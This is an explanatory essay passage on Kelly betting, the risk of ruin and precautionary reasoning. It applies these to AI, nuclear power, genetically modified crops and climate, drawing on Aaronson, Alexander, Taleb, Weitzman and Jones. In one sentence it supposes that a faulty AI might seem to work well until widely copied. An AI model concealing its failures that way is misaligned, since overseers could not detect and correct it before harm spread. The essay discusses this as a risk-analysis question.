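(1 + *f*)^0.75 × (1 − *f*)^0.25.

This is largest where its logarithm, 0.75 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.25 ln(1 − *f*), stops rising:

0.75 ÷ (1 + *f*) = 0.25 ÷ (1 − *f*), so *f* = 0.5.

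A gambler with a 75% chance of winning each even-money flip should stake half the money each time. The money will then typically grow by a factor of 1.5^0.75 × 0.5^0.25 ≈ 1.14, or 14%, per flip. Ferguson's *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games* shows that for any even-money bet with a chance *p* of winning above one half, the Kelly stake is a fraction 2*p* − 1 of the gambler's money.

| Share staked | Average gain per flip | Typical gain per flip | $1,000 after 30 wins and 10 losses |
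|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 10.0% | $45,500 |
| 50% | 25% | 14.0% | $187,300 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 7.6% | $18,600 |
| 90% | 45% | −9.0% | $23 |
| 100% | 50% | −100% | $0 |

The average gain rises all the way down the table, but a gambler who stakes more than about 84% of their bankroll each time will typically lose money, even though the odds are excellent.

Kelly said that his rule applies only where people can reinvest their winnings and choose how much to bet. His counterexample was a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and no reinvestment. That gambler should seek the highest average winnings, because losing this week's dollar doesn't affect next week's. Many decisions about technology are similar, since a failure costs the firm some of this year's profit but doesn't put it out of business.

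If a firm wants its capital to grow in the long run, as Kelly's gambler does, the less capital it has, the lower the failure rate it can accept from the $100 tool. With $20 million, the break-even failure rate is about 1 in 21,000 a day, close to the 1 in 20,000 that expected value gives. With $2.5 million it is 1 in 40,000, and with $2.1 million it is 1 in 64,000. A firm with exactly $2 million should refuse the tool at any failure rate above zero. It cannot reduce its stake by buying half a tool, but it can do so by paying for backups or insurance.

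### Nuclear power, AI and betting everything

Alexander was answering Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Aaronson recalls the activists of the 1970s and 1980s who opposed nuclear power and felt certain that they were saving the world. He says that by driving up the cost of reactors, they increased the world's reliance on fossil fuels and helped bring about the climate crisis. He concludes that people should be slow to shut down a technology out of fear.

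Aaronson also gave his "Faust parameter", the highest chance of an existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as perhaps 2%. He suggested that curiosity should outweigh fear until AI did at least 0.001% of the harm that people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. This threshold is a reasonable test for harms that build up gradually, but it cannot give warning of a harm that nobody survives.

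Alexander agrees with Aaronson about nuclear power. He says that building reactors at full speed might have led to one or two more Chernobyls but would have prevented tens of thousands of deaths a year from air pollution. The record of deaths per unit of electricity broadly supports this. However, one reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that reactors lost out mainly for financial reasons after governments deregulated electricity markets.

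He thinks AI is a different kind of bet. Society mostly recovered from its losses on leaded petrol, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, and thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused birth defects. Each of these put a small part of what humanity had at risk, but a technology that could destroy the world would risk all of it, which Kelly's rule forbids however good the odds.

Alexander compares two worlds that each try ten new technologies, with a 50% chance that each one goes badly. In one, the technologies are like nuclear power, and a few people die in accidents while everyone else lives in safety and abundance. In the other, they are like AI, and everyone dies unless all ten go well, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance and would bring unimaginable abundance.

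This conclusion depends mostly on the 50% figure. If each technology had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, humanity would survive all ten about 99% of the time. Alexander doesn't apply the rule literally. He says the first vaccination had perhaps a 1 in 100 billion chance of creating a plague that killed everyone, and he clearly thinks it was worth trying. He also agrees with Aaronson that it would be depressing if nobody ever tried to build AI. His argument shows that the possibility of ruin calls for a different kind of comparison, but it does not establish what chance of ruin is low enough.

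### Does the argument depend on how people value money?

A common objection is that Kelly's stake is best only for someone with logarithmic utility, for whom each doubling of their money is worth the same. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that every good case for the rule assumes this kind of utility somewhere. A person who cared only about average wealth would stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling it, and would do so again the next day. Most of us find that absurd, but on this view the reason is our preferences, not any special feature of repeated bets.

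The post also criticizes Kelly's shortcut of planning for the typical run. Suppose a gambler with $100 bets half of their money on each of 100 fair flips, where a win returns three times the stake. Each win doubles the money and each loss halves it, so the gambler breaks even with 50 wins. But 51 wins would leave $400 and 49 wins would leave $25. These two outcomes are about equally likely and average $212.50, so small departures from the typical run matter a great deal to anyone who cares about averages.

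Kelly wrote that his reason for using the logarithm of wealth "has nothing to do with" how the gambler values money, and based it on what happens over an endless series of bets. The physicist Ole Peters defends a similar view in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, arguing that the logarithm measures how fast one person's wealth grows over time, while the average describes many people betting at once. But Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune.

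A gambler who follows the Kelly rule can still do very badly over a finite number of bets. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes a simulation in which 1,000 gamblers each made 700 bets, with an average return of $1.14 per dollar staked. When they followed the Kelly rule, 166 finished with more than 100 times their money, but 130 finished no better off than they started, and one was left with $18 out of $1,000. When they bet half as much, only 46 failed to come out ahead, and the worst-off kept $145. The economist Paul Samuelson was therefore right that the rule does not guarantee a good result.

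This objection is weaker when the loss is human extinction. Alexander's argument then requires only that destroying the world would be much worse than doubling its wealth would be good, which most people accept whatever they think about logarithms. Logarithmic utility is too strict for this purpose. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so someone who applied it to all of humanity's wealth would refuse the vaccination too.

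### Does adoption come in degrees?

Another reader of Astral Codex Ten thinks the Kelly rule supports the opposite conclusion. This reader says that AI research is a million separate projects rather than one big decision, and that each chatbot or image generator is a small bet. A Kelly gambler bets a little, watches what happens, and bets more if things go well.

Learning from small trials works where a trial can cause only a limited disaster. One nuclear reactor can ruin a region but not the planet, so a country can build a few and learn from them. This approach doesn't help where a single trial puts everything at risk. Before the first test of a nuclear weapon, some physicists suspected that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, they understood the physics well enough to calculate correctly that it would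 not. No smaller test could have settled the question. The institute sees the same problem in sending messages to possible extraterrestrial civilisations, where nobody has an equivalent calculation.

Whether AI is more like reactors or the first bomb test depends on whether a system that could cause a global disaster would first fail in small, visible ways. Alexander worries that it would not. A faulty AI might appear to work well until there were millions of copies, and then what had looked like many small, separate risks would turn out to be one large risk, as with the 240 firms that run the same software.

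### Is refusing also a bet?

Another reader reverses Alexander's sentence, saying that refusing a technology is the 100% bet because it makes sense only for someone certain that the critics are right. According to a related comment, the risk from AI should hardly affect the decision if AI had a one in a million chance of killing everyone and nuclear war had a 10% chance of destroying civilisation this century.

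A 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to refuse most things, so certainty is too high a standard. The stronger point is that refusing a technology can also be dangerous. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of destroying itself this century without a new technology, and the technology would cut this to 5% while adding a 2% danger of its own. The total risk falls to about 7%, and a person who cared only about avoiding ruin should adopt it. If the technology added 6%, that person should refuse. But nobody can estimate such figures well, and people who want to build something can always find a danger it might remove.

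Stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, is a concrete example of this choice. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute notes that it could prevent the most catastrophic effects of warming but could also fail and cause a worse catastrophe.

People can usually reverse a decision to refuse a technology, but extinction is permanent. This favours waiting when waiting is safe, just as an owner might hold off clearing a forest because the loss would be hard to undo. The argument also assumes that refusal prevents the harm, but a country that gives up a technology may find that a rival has built it anyway.

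### A precautionary principle for ruin only

The precautionary principle is the rule that a suspected severe harm can justify holding back before the harm is proved. The mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration says only that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Nassim Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and three colleagues, proposes a much stricter version that covers far fewer cases.

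The "non-naive" precautionary principle applies only when a harm is both irreversible and systemic, meaning that it can spread through a whole system such as the biosphere. Anyone who proposes an action with a suspected risk of this kind must show with near-certainty that it is safe. For local harms, the principle's proponents recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They call it "non-naive" because it leaves people free to take risks that cannot spread. A person may die crossing the road, for example, but that death does not cause other people to die crossing roads. Sunstein objected that the precautionary principle forbids every choice, and the proponents reply that he missed the distinction between local harm and global ruin.

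Their main argument is that small risks of ruin add up. Taking a 1 in 10,000 risk once looks reasonable, but the chance of ruin is 63% after 10,000 repetitions and 99% after 46,000. Once ruin happens, the gains from earlier rounds are worthless. This holds if the risk stays constant, but if each repetition were half as risky as the last, the total risk would never exceed 1 in 5,000. Someone who expects a technology to become safer can therefore answer the argument.

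Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is permanent, so the loss is infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero outweighs every finite benefit. But almost any action has some tiny chance of contributing to global ruin. They answer that scratching one's nose is safe because nature has survived trillions of small variations, so the risk is practically zero. That is sensible, but someone still has to judge which risks are small enough to ignore, and treating ruin as an infinite loss doesn't help with that judgement.

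### Genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle does not apply to nuclear power as long as the amount is small enough for its dangers to stay local. They think it clearly applies to genetically modified crops, because these can crossbreed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control. Modified crops are also widely grown, and by 2014 they made up almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans. Traditional breeders change plants gradually and in many places, so a harmful variety tends to die out locally. Engineers, by contrast, can put a gene from a distant species into a crop, and farmers can plant it across a continent within a few years.

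People who apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops are not reassured by the absence of disaster so far, and they have a point. By the rule of three, thirty years of commercial planting without a global catastrophe are compatible with a yearly risk as high as 10%. Critics of the precautionary argument therefore need other evidence. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed about 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that eating these crops was riskier than eating conventional ones. Their committee compared patterns of disease in North America, where people had eaten modified foods since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where few had. It also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious problem, but farmers can manage that field by field.

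Critics also question the distinction between breeding and genetic engineering. Since the early twentieth century, breeders have exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and have released more than 3,000 varieties this way. These varieties spread through farming much as genetically modified ones do, yet few people call for a ban. Taleb and colleagues admit that planting one crop over vast areas is itself a global concern, which suggests that some of their worry is about monoculture, not genetic engineering.

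The biggest gap in Taleb and colleagues' argument is the step from "it can spread" to "it can cause ruin". A gene that spreads widely may be harmless, or may make a plant less able to survive in the wild. They reply that no one can foresee every harm in a complex system. That is true, but it also applies to a new pesticide or an invasive plant in a garden centre.

Refusing genetically modified crops can also lead to deaths. Golden rice contains a substance that the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization estimates that vitamin A deficiency blinds at least 250,000 children a year. Taleb and colleagues compare citing famine as a reason to grow such crops to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and they point out that vitamin supplements already exist. The comparison fits only if the crop could plausibly cause global ruin, which is the point in dispute.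 In April 2024 a Philippine court revoked the permit to grow golden rice commercially, citing the lack of scientific certainty about its safety.

### When expected loss has no limit

The infinite loss in the case against modified crops is an assumption. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that an unlimited expected loss can also follow from standard economics, a result he called the dismal theorem.

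People have only a short record from which to estimate how widely future outcomes might vary. If outcomes follow a bell curve whose spread is uncertain, a forecaster who allows for that uncertainty will produce a forecast with fat tails. More data makes the tails thinner, but with any finite amount they remain fatter than a bell curve's.

The argument also depends on money being worth more to people who have less. Under a formula economists often use, a tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable. Suppose each further tenfold fall is only a tenth as likely as the last.

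| Consumption falls to | Chance | Value of an extra dollar | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of today's | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 10 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 100 |

Each row adds more to the total than all the rows above it, so the total has no limit. People who accepted the calculation would give up almost everything today to guarantee themselves slightly more in the worst futures. Weitzman did not think anyone should. He put a limit on the loss, based on how much people pay to reduce their own risk of death, and showed that the answer then depends heavily on that limit. He concluded that economists who leave out the tail should be much less confident in their advice on climate policy.

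The Yale climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tails have to be fat enough, and the value of an extra dollar has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that a society should pay almost any price to remove the slightest chance of extinction. For example, people would have to spend most of their income on deflecting an asteroid that had a negligible chance of hitting the Earth, which nobody does and few would defend.

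Nordhaus also tried extreme assumptions in his own model of the climate and the economy. The model produced a catastrophe only when he combined very high sensitivity to carbon dioxide, steeply rising damage and governments that did nothing as the evidence came in. This is reassuring only if the evidence comes early enough to act on, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries.

Weitzman replied in 2011 that the infinite result was not his main point. An analyst can remove the infinity by capping the loss, but the cap may then determine the result, and nobody has good evidence for where to set it. Nordhaus is right that a government cannot use the theorem to decide how much to spend, but his reply does not solve this problem. A buyer who caps the worst loss from the $100 tool has the same problem on a smaller scale.

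### Putting a finite price on extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, assigns extinction a finite loss by counting everyone's remaining years of life and valuing those years as governments do when they write safety rules. In a 2024 article he imagined that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone, and asked how large a risk people should accept.

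With logarithmic utility, the acceptable chance of death can be as high as one in three. Kelly's gambler also has logarithmic utility but never risks everything, because Kelly's formula makes having nothing infinitely bad. Jones instead assigns a utility of zero to being dead, so a person who dies loses only the finite value of the years ahead.

A cruder calculation than Jones's shows what the acceptable risk of extinction depends on. By his figures, the remaining 40 years of an average American's life are worth about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 years of consumption for each year lived. The table gives the highest risk that a self-interested person should accept if AI would make everyone ten times richer.

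| Value of extra money | If incomes would not grow without AI | If incomes would triple without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 34% | 18% |
| Falls off faster (each extra dollar worth 100 times less to someone 10 times richer) | 17% | 4% |

*‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension of Jones's article for non-economists, finds that allowing for growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks, as the right-hand column illustrates. Longer lives strengthen that case. If AI also doubled the length of life, the acceptable risk in this example would exceed 50% in every cell, because people would be risking years of life to gain more years. Jones likewise found that large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality.

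These percentages, which many people will find shocking, come from counting only the welfare of people now alive and assuming that the gains reach everybody. Anyone who gives any weight to future generations, or thinks that being ten times richer would not change life much, should accept far lower ones.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. U.S. government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than U.S. annual GDP per head.

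What matters, though, is how much risk the money removes. Jones assumes that without any spending there is a 1% chance of extinction, about ten years away, and that half of this risk is removable. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. In his notation, the risk after spending *x* is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αN*x*),

where δ₀ is the initial risk, φ is the removable share, *N* is the number of people and α measures how well the money works.

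With these figures, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the chance of extinction from 1% to about 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best choice is to spend 8.3% of GDP. When Jones drew the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges, the best level of spending averaged above 8% of GDP, and spending at least 1% was worthwhile in most cases. These calculations do not count future generations.

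Under the main assumptions in Jones's equation, spending to reduce existential risk from AI is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 0.24%. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of that risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These estimates are opinions, but even if they were twenty times too high, the risk would still be near or above the threshold.

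The weakest input is how well spending reduces the risk. Nobody knows whether a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk or a hundredth of it, and Jones finds that spending nothing can be best if money does little and the risk is low. The 15.8% figure is therefore too uncertain to settle on, but his result is a good reason to find out what works.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They reject arguments that rest on the vast number of people who might live in the future, because such arguments would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today and a democratic government could not adopt them. Their objection closely resembles Nordhaus's reply to Weitzman.

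### When faster progress is a reason to go slower

Jones's papers treat the risk as a single event. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology while people are still learning whether it is dangerous. The damage in their model is large but finite. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and a sector using it when disaster strikes may be unable to switch back. For example, they suggest that schools might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harm students.

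A sector should adopt the new technology when the gain from using it this year exceeds

chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × (value of the old output lost + value of the lasting net damage).

Suppose a sector produces $100 a year with the old technology and $120 with the new one. After a disaster, the new technology would do $240 of damage a year, leaving a net loss of $120. The chance that the technology is dangerous starts at 20%. If it is, the disaster has a 10% chance of striking each year, and a sector using it then has a 50% chance of being stuck. The old technology improves by 2% a year and people discount the future at 5%. If the new technology improves by 3% a year, the expected loss in the first year is

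0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × ($100/0.03 + $120/0.02) ≈ $93,

which is far more than the $20 gain. The sector should wait. Each year without a disaster makes danger less likely, and after about 12 years the gain exceeds the expected loss.

If the new technology improves by 4% a year instead, the sector should wait nearly 14 years, and at 4.9% almost 30. Faster improvement makes the technology more attractive, but it also makes the damage grow faster, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore conclude that a more powerful technology should sometimes be introduced more slowly. Their result doesn't assume any dislike of risk, but it does depend on the damage being large and growing in step with the technology's power.

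In one model, sectors where a disaster would do less damage should adopt a technology first, and the rest should follow as people grow more confident that it is safe. Unregulated firms adopt too fast because part of the damage falls on others. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, using AI to produce disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct both problems. If governments cannot set such taxes, they can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

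Like Arrow and Fisher's analysis of waiting, the model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) examines what happens if they learn mainly by using it. Delay then postpones the discovery of harms as well as the harms themselves, so faster adoption can be better, especially if people can reverse it. Learning through use seems the more realistic assumption for most software. But the argument for faster adoption fails for a technology whose first serious harm might be irreversible, because nobody could then use what they had learned.
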